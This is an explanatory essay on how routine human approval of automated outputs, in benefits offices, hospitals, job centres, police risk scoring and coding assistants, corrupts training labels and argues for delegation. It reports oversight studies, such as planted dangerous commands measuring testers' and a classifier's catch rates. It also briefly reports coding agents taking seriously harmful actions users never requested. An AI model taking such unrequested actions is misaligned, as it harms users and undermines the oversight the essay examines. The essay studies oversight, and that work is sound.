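# How routine human approval of automated outputs changes what the system is asked to do

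## What an approval is and how it can feed back into a system

In many organisations, a computer system proposes an action, such as refusing a loan or running a command on a server, and a person has to approve it before it takes effect. This arrangement, usually called human-in-the-loop decision-making, lets the system handle the volume while relying on the person to stop its mistakes. Organisations often keep the person's answers and later use them to train the system, or as evidence that it can manage with less supervision. When people approve out of habit, both uses rely on approvals given without checking the output.

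How much the person decides varies. Baumann (2025) writes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that loan officers present decisions that algorithms have largely settled beforehand. Employers who score job applicants with software told Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that hiring managers review the scores and then pick candidates by hand. But in *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. For those applicants, the score was in effect the decision. Under British law, as the ICO interprets it in its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a decision is solely automated if no meaningful human involvement went into it, even if a person clicks to approve it at the end.

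An *operator* is the person who must accept, change or reject a system's output before it takes effect. Changing or rejecting an output is an *override*. The *approval rate* is the share of outputs that operators accept unchanged, and the *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that they reject. People easily confuse the two. A log of operators' clicks is enough to calculate the approval rate, but calculating the catch rate also requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

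*Habitual approval* means accepting an output by routine, without a check that could have led to rejection. Such an approval may well be correct, and most are if the system is good. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. It differs from habitual approval because an operator can show it even after reading the whole file, which a habitual approver has not opened.

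### A benefits office with 10,000 claims

In this invented example, an office processes 10,000 benefit claims. A system proposes a decision on each claim, and an operator approves or rejects it. The system is wrong on 600 claims, so its true accuracy is 94%. The operators catch 15% of the errors, making 90 overrides, and reject no correct decisions.

| | Approved | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
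| System right | 9,400 | 0 | 9,400 |
| System wrong | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| All claims | 9,910 | 90 | 10,000 |

The approval rate is 99.1%. The office's managers see only the bottom row, because filling in the other two would require knowing the right answer to every claim, and nobody at the office does. The record therefore shows 510 wrong decisions as approved, with nothing to distinguish them from the 9,400 right ones.

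Suppose a manager wants to know how accurate the system is and compares its outputs with the recorded decisions. They differ on 90 claims, which gives an accuracy of 99.1%. The arithmetic is correct, but this figure is about five points too high.

### One wrong approval, and a loop

Each of the 510 wrong approvals harms either a claimant, who goes without money the office owes her, or the office, which pays out money it should have kept. If nobody uses the record of the approval again, the harm is limited to that claim, and claim number 10,001 is treated as it would have been if the operator had caught the error. Approvals create a loop only when they change how the system behaves later or how much the office lets it do.

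Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, give an example from intensive care. A model wrongly marks a patient as terminally ill, the doctors accept the prediction and move the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies earlier than necessary. This single error becomes a feedback loop if the hospital retrains the model on its records, because the death is then treated as the correct answer, and training pushes the model towards the same prediction for similar patients.

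A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on predictions that affect what they predict, calls the intensive-care pattern self-fulfilling and also describes a self-negating one. A hospital's model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, so staff arrange extra follow-up care and the patient stays well. The record now contains a high-risk patient who never returned. A model retrained on many such cases will underestimate the risk for patients who would come back without the extra care, even though its earlier predictions were sound.

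### Approvals as training material

An approval affects a system's later behaviour most directly through training. A *label* is the recorded answer for a case, which a model learns to reproduce. In the benefits office, the label for each claim is the recorded decision, which for 9,910 claims is the system's own output. Some developers instead use approvals as a *reward*, a score the model is trained to increase, and count each acceptance as a success.

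Approvals can feed back into a model without anyone being careless. In a standard technique called incremental learning, developers update a model with new labels as they come in, while the model is in use. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) explains that developers do this because the population a model serves drifts away from the data it started with, and the people using the model may be the ones who notice that it has started performing worse. The technique works because users' labels contain information the model lacked. A habitual approval only repeats the model's output under a person's name, so it adds no new information.

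*Error amplification* occurs when a model gets worse because developers retrain it on labels corrupted by its own errors. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) introduces the term and describes the process with a rule simple enough to simulate. Each case has a true label of 1 or 0. In the paper's hospital data, the label is whether the patient dies within 48 hours. True 1s are always recorded as 1. If the true label is 0 and the model wrongly outputs 1, the case is recorded as 1 with probability *p*. This probability covers both the chance that people follow the error and the chance that following it produces the outcome.

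In the benefits office, an approved error goes straight into the record, so *p* is the share of errors that operators miss, 0.85. Adam and colleagues mostly set *p* to 1, the worst case, in which nobody corrects anything. They also warn that such a model can get worse while its score against the recorded labels looks stable or even improves, so the manager who measured 99.1% would see nothing wrong.

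Retraining would not necessarily harm the benefits office's system. If the operators entered the right decision on the 90 claims they overrode, the record contains 510 errors, compared with 600 in the raw outputs, so it is slightly more accurate than they were. Whether a model trained on this record would be more or less than 94% accurate depends on which errors the operators caught and how the developers retrain, so it can't be determined from the totals alone.

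### Approvals as an argument for delegation

Approvals can change what a system does even if nobody retrains it. *Delegation* means letting the system handle cases or actions that previously needed an operator's approval. A manager who sees that operators accepted 9,910 of 10,000 outputs may reasonably question whether the operators are needed, and start letting some types of claim through without them. The model is unchanged, but some of its outputs are now decisions instead of proposals.

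In software, both users and vendors delegate approvals. In its manual mode, Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission before it acts, but users can write standing rules that let certain commands through without a question. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans so that an automated check reviews actions in new sessions instead of the user, unless the user has chosen otherwise.

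In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. Citing its own tests, it argues that an automated check would be safer. People can therefore use a high approval rate to argue for delegation, either because they think attentive operators have found the system good or because they think inattentive operators' approval was adding little.

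### What delegation takes away

An *independent label* is a label made by someone who has not seen the system's output. Before the benefits office bought its system, clerks decided every claim from the file, so all the labels were independent. Hospitals can collect independent labels in a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions about real patients but clinicians never see the predictions. Adam and colleagues point out that a silent trial cannot reveal error amplification, because nobody acts on the predictions. Once operators see the output before deciding, their decisions are no longer independent of it. Their overrides still give some information about where the system goes wrong, but there are no overrides after delegation.

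Suppose the invented office delegates all 10,000 claims. Wrong decisions rise from 510 to 600 because nobody catches the 90 errors that reviewers used to override. Overrides fall from 90 to zero, so a manager who tracks quality by counting overrides would report an improvement.

This third route makes the other two harder to correct. Once clerks stop deciding cases from the file, the office has no independent decisions to compare with its corrupted labels or to give it a reason to take the delegation back.

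### Where the routes sit among known feedback loops

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes automated decision-making as a chain in which a person arrives from the population, the system measures some of that person's features, a model predicts an outcome, and a decision follows. A feedback loop forms when the decision affects an earlier link. The paper names five loops according to what the decision changes: who turns up next time (sampling), what those people are like (individual), what the system measures about them (feature), what outcome occurs (outcome), or what data the model trains on (ML model). An approved output stored as a label belongs to the ML model loop. The intensive-care death belongs to the outcome loop because the decision changed what happened to the patient before anyone recorded it. Delegation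 fits none of the five because it changes the decision rule, which in the paper's notation turns predictions into decisions, and no loop in the classification ends there. A human decision-maker may bring in outside information, while in a fully automated system the rule uses the prediction alone. Pagan and colleagues do say that others can extend their scheme. The loss of independent decisions comes closest to a side effect they mention for the ML model loop, where past decisions also shape the data on which developers evaluate the model, so the evaluation goes wrong along with the training.

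### Why the loop has to be shown

A very good system would also have a high approval rate. Imagine a second invented office, again with 10,000 claims, whose system is wrong on only 90 of them and whose operators catch every one. Its log shows 9,910 approvals and 90 overrides, the same as the first office's log to the last digit. As long as operators reject nothing that is right, the relation is

approval rate = 1 − (error rate × catch rate).

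The approval rate is 1 − (0.06 × 0.15) for the first office and 1 − (0.009 × 1) for the second, which is 0.991 in both cases. One equation can't determine both the error rate and the catch rate, and collecting more approvals does not help. Distinguishing the offices requires outside information, for instance from *seeded errors* (known wrong outputs placed among real ones, with no effect in the world, to measure the catch rate) or *blind review* (a second judgement by someone who can see neither the output nor the first decision).

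The 97% at Anthropic has the same ambiguity. The company concedes that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which users are right to approve. But inattention is the better explanation because, in a separate experiment, paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. The ICO drew a similar distinction. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator was concerned about reviewers who both routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

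To prove a feedback loop, someone has to show more than inattentive approval. They also have to show that the approvals went into a training set or a decision about permissions, and that the system later behaved differently as a result. For training, Pagan and colleagues hold that there is no ML model loop if the new data would have entered the training set whatever the decision was. The benefits office could have a 15% catch rate and 510 wrong decisions on file and still have no loop, if it retrained only on independent labels and never widened the system's remit.

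Even where a feedback loop exists, it may not do damage or grow without limit. Pagan and colleagues simulated a content platform whose system at first underestimated one group's interest in an item. Feedback from the recommendations corrected the measurements, and the bias disappeared. In another simulation, recommending the item made users more likely to click it, and withholding it made them less likely to. The retrained model came to predict these altered clicks instead of the users' real interest. Its error grew for about 10,000 steps, then levelled off at roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

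## Why approvals become routine

Psychologists were studying inattentive approval long before people began signing off on language models' work. Much of the early research dealt with pilots and control-room staff, who watch machines that almost never fail. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that both experts and novices monitored automation poorly when other tasks competed for their attention. Practice did not fix this, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. Routine approval is therefore more likely to result from the work that organisations give operators than from laziness or poor selection.

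### Checks that seldom find anything

As a system becomes more accurate, an operator finds fewer errors for the same amount of checking. In the invented benefits office, the system is wrong on 6% of claims, so an operator who checked every file perfectly would open about 17 files for each error she found. If the office bought a system that was wrong on 0.9% of claims, she would open about 111. At ten minutes a file, the time needed to find one error would rise from just under three hours to more than eighteen.

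Whether a check is worth her while also depends on what happens after she finds something. Checking pays, from the operator's own point of view, if

*e* × (*b* − *r*) > *k*,

where *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *b* is what catching an error is worth to her, *r* is the trouble of rejecting it, and *k* is the cost of the check. (This assumes that a check always finds the error.) Suppose she would give up an hour of her own time to stop one wrong decision. With a 6% error rate and effortless rejection, a check is worth up to 3.6 minutes. If every rejection requires a form that takes 20 minutes, that drops to 2.4 minutes. With the better system and the form, it is about 22 seconds.

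Operators don't calculate this, but one whose checks keep finding nothing wrong will probably shorten them and can arrive at much the same answer.

The operator and the office may also disagree about *b*. A missed error can leave a claimant without money for rent, but it has no consequences for the operator if nobody traces it back to her. The form discourages review from the start, because an operator who already knows she won't go through with a rejection has no reason to open the file.

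### The 1,053 testers

With programming assistants, approvals also become routine because there are so many of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code by default asked users to approve every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, often in the middle of something else. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off the permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

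To find out how well people check such prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described to them as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested its classifier, an automated check that blocks actions it rates as risky, on the same commands.

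The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All commands | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

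If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). On these numbers, the human check adds about half a percentage point to what the classifier stops alone. It might add more in practice if people who see fewer prompts read them more carefully, or less if they assume the classifier has already dealt with anything serious.

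Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Repetition may have worn them down, but part of the drop could also come from differences between the testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Only testers whose sessions ran to more than 50 prompts could be in the late group, and they may also have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous commands at random.

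The 17% is in some ways more informative, because it shows that even early in a session, about five out of six testers approved a command that should have stopped them. Fatigue within the session can't explain that. Either their ordinary work had already given them the habit of approving commands without reading them, or nothing about the study gave them a reason to read.

The second possibility is the experiment's main weakness. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not theirs, and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. A developer whose own project is at risk has a larger *b* and may well catch more. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own work.

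Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code. It commissioned the study and published the numbers to support making the automated check the default. Its account of the experiment does not include how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Some evidence from real use points the same way as the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence about causes than the experiment, because users had chosen their own mode and may have used the two for different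 kinds of work.

### Prompts and plans

The same Claude Code users who reject only 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic treats this as a difference in scrutiny, but plans may also be wrong more often, since they involve more guessing about what the user wants.

If users reject only wrong outputs, the rejection rate equals the error rate times the catch rate, as with the two benefits offices. A catch rate can't exceed 100%, so at least 39% of plans must be wrong. Commands must be wrong less often, so attention can't be the whole explanation. Hardly anyone would keep using a tool that got at least 39% of its commands wrong, and that error rate doesn't fit Anthropic's view that most prompts are for safe, routine commands.

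Apart from any difference in error rates, users probably also read plans more carefully. If they caught mistakes at the testers' rate of 13.6% in both places, they could reject at most 13.6% of plans, even if every plan were wrong. They reject almost three times as many.

This half of the argument is less certain because it uses a catch rate from the test environment. If real users caught half of the mistakes in both commands and plans, the figures would imply that 6% of commands and 78% of plans were wrong. The 78% is less implausible than it sounds, because "wrong" here includes any plan the user wanted to amend. Sending back a draft is a normal part of planning, and a user may do it without having spotted any danger. Planting a known flaw in a sample of plans would separate the two explanations, but Anthropic's experiment planted dangerous commands only in permission prompts.

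### When only a rejection needs a reason

Software used in government offices often makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which picks out migrants and recommends immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to give an explanation only when they reject a recommendation. They also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection.

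The Home Office told the ICO that staff are free to accept or reject each recommendation and that it sets no targets for either. Both accounts can be true, because an official without a target still has a backlog, and the explanation still takes time to write. Privacy International's article gives no acceptance rate, so its warning about rubber-stamping is an inference from the system's design. The group has since sent the ICO its evidence on IPIC in *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025).

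From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third fell into the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes. Counsellors could change the profile that the software suggested. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases. The two researchers later put the share at below 4%.

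A counsellor who wanted to change a suggested profile had to type a justification. The software also warned that it recorded all such changes, and the ministry could inspect them. Accepting the suggestion attracted no attention. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

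Counsellors were probably short of time. In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. According to ministry statistics, the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015, most interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions.

Many staff did not trust the software, even though the override rate was under 1%. AlgorithmWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. People can approve nearly everything a system produces while thinking little of it if disagreeing is enough of a nuisance.

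Not all of those approvals were habitual. Counsellors entered most of the answers that determined the score, and they had plenty of room to interpret them. The list of 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. One counsellor said she recorded "too much competition" when she thought the real obstacle was the lack of an address. Some staff used their answers to steer the score towards the profile they had in mind. A counsellor who does this doesn't need to override the score, so the log records her approval of a result she arranged herself.

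So at least two kinds of behaviour lie behind the 0.58%. Sometimes the counsellor never really considered the case, and sometimes she decided it before the software did. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human cognition, but *How Context Matters*, a study of the same Polish system, found that policy, workplace organisation, professional norms and the technology itself all affected how well staff could oversee the algorithm.

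### A score that officers could only raise

Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The score helps determine what protection she gets, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Writers on VioGén often say that officers leave the score unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, takes this figure from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also attributes it to a 2014 study. In The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), Spanish officials again gave a figure of about 95%, but they may have been repeating the old number rather than citing a newer count.

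The override rate comes from a system that Spain has since changed. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) introduced a new protocol for assessing risk, and El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model abolishes the lowest risk level, which had meant that police saw no particular risk. The current rate might be quite different.

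The old 95% figure is also hard to interpret. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain that an officer could raise the risk level but not lower it. An officer who thought a score was too high had to leave it alone, and the record would count this as agreement. The figure is therefore evidence of whether officers were willing to overrule the software only in cases where the score was too low.

Scores that are too low can get someone killed. According to The Star, about 8% of women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk later reported further harm. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after being assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the victims had a score of negligible or low risk.

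These figures show that the system made serious mistakes of a kind that officers had the power to correct, but not how many an attentive officer would have corrected. A woman can be in danger even if nothing in her file on the day of the assessment contradicts a low score, and a careful officer would then leave the score unchanged. To calculate a catch rate, someone would have to go back through the files and work out what the officers could have known.

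### Looking and still following

Making operators look at the case may not be enough, because habitual approval may not be the whole problem. Mammography is a useful test, because a radiologist can't report on an image without examining it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on the standard scale, which runs from a normal result to a probable cancer. Each image was shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

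Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists and about 45% for very experienced ones.

The radiologists had the contrary evidence on the screen when they accepted wrong suggestions, so this is automation bias. Rare errors can't explain it, since 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Nor can a form that makes disagreeing more work, because the radiologists had to enter a rating whether or not they agreed. An office that fixed its forms and cut its caseloads could still have this problem. The experiment took place outside normal clinical work, though, and a hospital would presumably notice if its system made errors this often and stop trusting it.

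### Attempts to restore attention

One remedy is to make the operator commit to an answer before seeing the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, which asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. An AI system suggested swaps, some of them wrong. In one version, participants decided first and could then revise their answer. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or click to ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

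Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. This is a practical problem for software vendors, and for managers whose staff can bypass those designs. The designs also gave more benefit to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the people most in need of help. And the study's task, swapping ingredients, is very different from reading the fortieth benefits file of the day.

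A first judgement also gives the office an independent label, but it takes time. If a proper decision takes ten minutes, the benefits office would need almost 1,700 hours for its 10,000 claims, and it presumably bought the system to avoid that work. It could ask for a first judgement on only 500 claims, which would take about 83 hours, but it would have no particular reason to expect operators to be more alert on the other 9,500.

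Another approach is to ask people less often and about bigger things. The contrast between plans and permission prompts suggests this might work, and so does the inequality, because if software filters out the routine cases, a larger share of what remains is wrong and each check is more likely to find something. Claude Code's automated check already works somewhat like this. It returns the user to manual approval after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the prompts appear when something has been going wrong. But Anthropic gives no catch rate for these prompts, and the 39% for plans can't be used instead because it is a rejection rate.

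The forms would be easier to change. An agency could stop requiring an explanation for rejections, or also require one for a sample of acceptances. The first change would make disagreeing less work, but the agency would lose a record of why its staff disagreed, which is useful for improving the system. The second would make accepting without thought more work, until operators found a sentence they could paste every time. Both ideas follow from the incentives in Poland and at the Home Office, but the evidence here does not measure the effect of either.

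Official guidance tends to favour gentler measures. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends training and support for operators, explainable decisions and a clear interface. These may well help operators who want to check but don't know how. However, Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives little reason to expect training to reduce automation bias much, and in the ingredient experiment, showing an explanation beside the suggestion protected people from it less well than making them stop and think.

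## How approved outputs become training labels

The database records the same approval whether an operator studied a claim for ten minutes or clicked without reading it. If developers later train the system on that database, both approvals count as correct answers, and the system learns the errors that operators let through. Most of the evidence on how much damage this does comes from simulations, since organisations seldom know which of their records are wrong.

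### One claim through a retraining

Suppose a claimant at a benefits office has two part-time jobs, and the system counts one of her wages twice. It estimates a 51% chance that she is ineligible. The office's cut-off is 50%, so the system proposes a refusal. The operator approves the refusal, and the database stores the details of the claim with the decision "refused".

At the end of the year, developers retrain the system. Training adjusts the model to bring its scores as close as possible to the recorded decisions. A recorded refusal counts as a score of 100%, so training pushes this claim's score up from 51%. Adam and colleagues describe the same effect in their simulations, where the model becomes more confident about cases it had only just got wrong.

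Retraining also changes the scores of claims that resemble hers. Another claimant with two jobs might have scored 46% last year and been paid. After retraining, she might score 55%, and if the operator approves that refusal too, the next training set will contain one more example of the same mistake. Because a model's errors fall on similar claims, they form a pattern that the next model can learn. Clerks' typing errors would probably do less harm, since they occur across all sorts of claims and tend to cancel out.

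### The label rule

Under Adam and colleagues' label rule, a true 0 that the model marks as 1 is recorded as 1 with probability *p*, and every other label is recorded correctly. If the model marks a share *γ* of true 0s as 1 (its *false-positive rate*), then a share *γ* × *p* of true 0s is recorded as 1. For example, if *γ* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.5, 10% of true 0s are recorded as 1.

In the benefits office, the label is the decision itself, so *p* is the share of errors that operators miss, 0.85. In a hospital, the label is the patient's outcome, so *p* also depends on how often acting on a wrong prediction causes the predicted outcome. If doctors acted on 85% of the wrong predictions of death, and one in ten of those patients died as a result, *p* would be 0.085.

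Adam and colleagues set *p* to 1 in most of their runs, which, taken literally, means that every patient for whom the model wrongly predicts death then dies. Their worst case therefore describes an office where the approval itself is the label better than it describes the intensive-care unit that supplied their data.

### Two decades of simulated updates

Adam and colleagues trained models to predict death within 48 hours. They used about 31,000 cases, each with 48 measurements, from MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from an intensive-care unit in Boston. They started with patients from 1996 to 1998. For each later year, they applied the label rule, retrained the model and tested it on the following year's patients. Because the model had played no part in the patients' care, the researchers had uncorrupted labels throughout and could measure its real performance, which a hospital using the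 model could not do.

They measured that performance mainly by the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Models with a higher false-positive rate at launch deteriorated more. Developers often pick the cut-off that maximises *F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right. This produces a high false-positive rate, which was 0.19 on the intensive-care data. The researchers used a stricter cut-off that reduced the rate to 0.09 but slightly lowered F1 at launch. After 2002, the models with the stricter cut-off did better on average.

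Adam and colleagues point out that no single false-positive rate is safe for every task, because the damage also depends on how common the predicted event is. If 100 of 10,000 patients will die, a model with a 1% false-positive rate will wrongly predict death for 99 of the 9,900 survivors. If all those errors entered the record, it would show 199 deaths, about half of them false.

In the simulation, halving *p* worked considerably better than halving the false-positive rate, although either change halves the number of corrupted labels. A stricter cut-off removes only the borderline false alarms and leaves those about which the model is most confident, whereas a *p* of 0.5 corrects half of all false alarms at random, including the confident ones. A human correction may therefore improve a training set more than removing a false alarm with a stricter cut-off does. But this depends on operators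 catching errors at random, as the simulation assumes. If they catch the odd-looking errors and all miss the plausible ones, most of the corrupted labels in the next training set will be plausible errors.

Model size made no clear difference when the initial false-positive rate was 0.1. At 0.2, large neural networks deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted measurements. A large network can fit almost any set of labels, including wrong ones. That flexibility helps when the labels are clean. Without error amplification, the largest network overtook logistic regression once enough data had accumulated.

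Frequent updates did much more harm than occasional ones when the developers trained only on a moving window of recent cases, but no more harm when they kept all the old data. The model did not influence the labels on cases from before its launch, so keeping those cases dilutes the corrupted labels.

### Why measured accuracy can hold steady

Suppose that after some years of retraining, the benefits office's system is wrong on 900 of 10,000 claims instead of 600, so its true accuracy has fallen from 94% to 91%. If operators still catch 15% of the errors, they override 135 claims. A manager who compares the system's outputs with the recorded decisions will then find an apparent accuracy of 98.65%, down from 99.1%, which is a fall of less than half a point when the true fall is three points.

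If the operators have meanwhile come to rely on the system and catch only 10% of its errors, they override 90 claims. The manager's figure is then 99.1%, the same as at the start. If they caught only 5%, it would have risen to 99.55%. Setting aside part of the database for testing would not help her, because the same operators reviewed the decisions in that part.

In a silent trial, clinicians never see the predictions, so *p* in the label rule is 0. The trial correctly measures the model's error rate at launch, but those errors cannot change any labels.

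### When a correct alert spoils the record

Correct outputs can also damage training data, as when extra follow-up care for the discharged patient made a sound prediction look wrong. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that the more effective such a system is, the faster its performance will seem to decline.

Adam and colleagues exclude prevented events from their definition of error amplification and say that these events need different remedies. An error that carries through into the labels makes a model look more accurate than it is and leads it to raise more alarms, while a prevented event makes it look less accurate and leads it to raise fewer. Attentive operators reduce the first problem but can add to the second, because they act on correct alerts. If a hospital has both problems, its accuracy figure may look about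 right even though its labels are wrong in both directions.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the second problem with data on 130,000 patients. They varied the *effective intervention rate*, the share of correct alerts that staff follow and that prevent the event. In one simulation, using MIMIC-IV records, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, with its cut-off set to catch 90% of them. At an effective intervention rate of only 5%, one retraining lowered the model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and its *specificity*, the share of survivors it left unflagged, from 44% to 27%. Performance levelled off after one or two retrainings. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, which covers the later published version, reports that one retraining reduced specificity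 by 9% to 39%.

Prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop. The simulation also turned 1% of the model's correct low-risk predictions into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had rated them safe. Because most patients survive, even this low rate can create almost as many false labels as prevented deaths do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model flags 90 of them. A 5% intervention rate removes four or five deaths from the record. If the model also correctly rates 396 of the 900 survivors as low-risk, 1% neglect adds about four deaths.

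Using one model can also damage the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model to predict kidney injury and then trained a new one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. At the 5% rate, the kidney model removed 18 deaths from the record, and the new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. So even a hospital that never retrains its kidney model could train other models on records that the kidney model has altered.

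Retraining repeatedly does not necessarily correct the problem. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that a risk score that developers keep updating this way may end up predicting its own effect or swinging between two values.

### An estimate from a working hospital

The closest thing to a measurement comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to warn staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews before deciding whether to retrain the model. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act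 on the alerts they agreed with.

The researchers concluded that an effective intervention rate of about 10% best matched their observations, and then simulated retraining. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. A model that started at 0.80 and lost a full 2% in each of five retrainings would end at about 0.72.

Only the alerts and the staff's reactions come from real use; the loss in AUC is simulated. The study covers one hospital and seems to have appeared only as a poster, in 2025. Vaid and colleagues found a very different loss, almost 10% after one retraining at half the intervention rate, so another hospital would be unwise to use either estimate for its own model.

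### Correcting a draft

In all these cases, the labels are a by-product of other work. Developers also pay annotators to produce labels, often by correcting a model's draft. When annotators approve a draft, they create a training label.

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, asked 18 clinicians, most of them senior medical students, to mark the clinical terms in hospital notes and match each to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. Some received notes in which software had already marked and matched many of the terms. When a suggested match was wrong, the median user accepted it 17% of the time. One group also saw suggestions that marked the wrong words, such as "sister", which is not a clinical term, and kept a third of them.

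These catch rates, roughly 83% and 67%, are far higher than the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. But they cover only what the software had marked, and a draft can also leave things out. Among terms the software had not marked, the median user with suggestions found 58%, compared with 74% for users without them.

Overall, the suggestions still made the annotations slightly more complete. Out of every 100 terms in the notes, the software marked 76, about 65 of them with the right match. Users without suggestions missed about nine of those 65, and users with suggestions missed fewer than one. Of the 24 unmarked terms, users without suggestions missed about six and users with suggestions about ten. The suggestions therefore saved about eight terms and lost about four. (These are rough figures, since only three people worked without suggestions in this part of the study.)

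This trade-off is good for a hospital that wants a list of diagnoses, but it may be bad for developers who want to improve the software. The software could already find the eight extra terms. It had missed the four lost terms, and training on the finished notes teaches it again not to mark them. The same label rule applies here, except that the corrupted labels are false 0s instead of false 1s.

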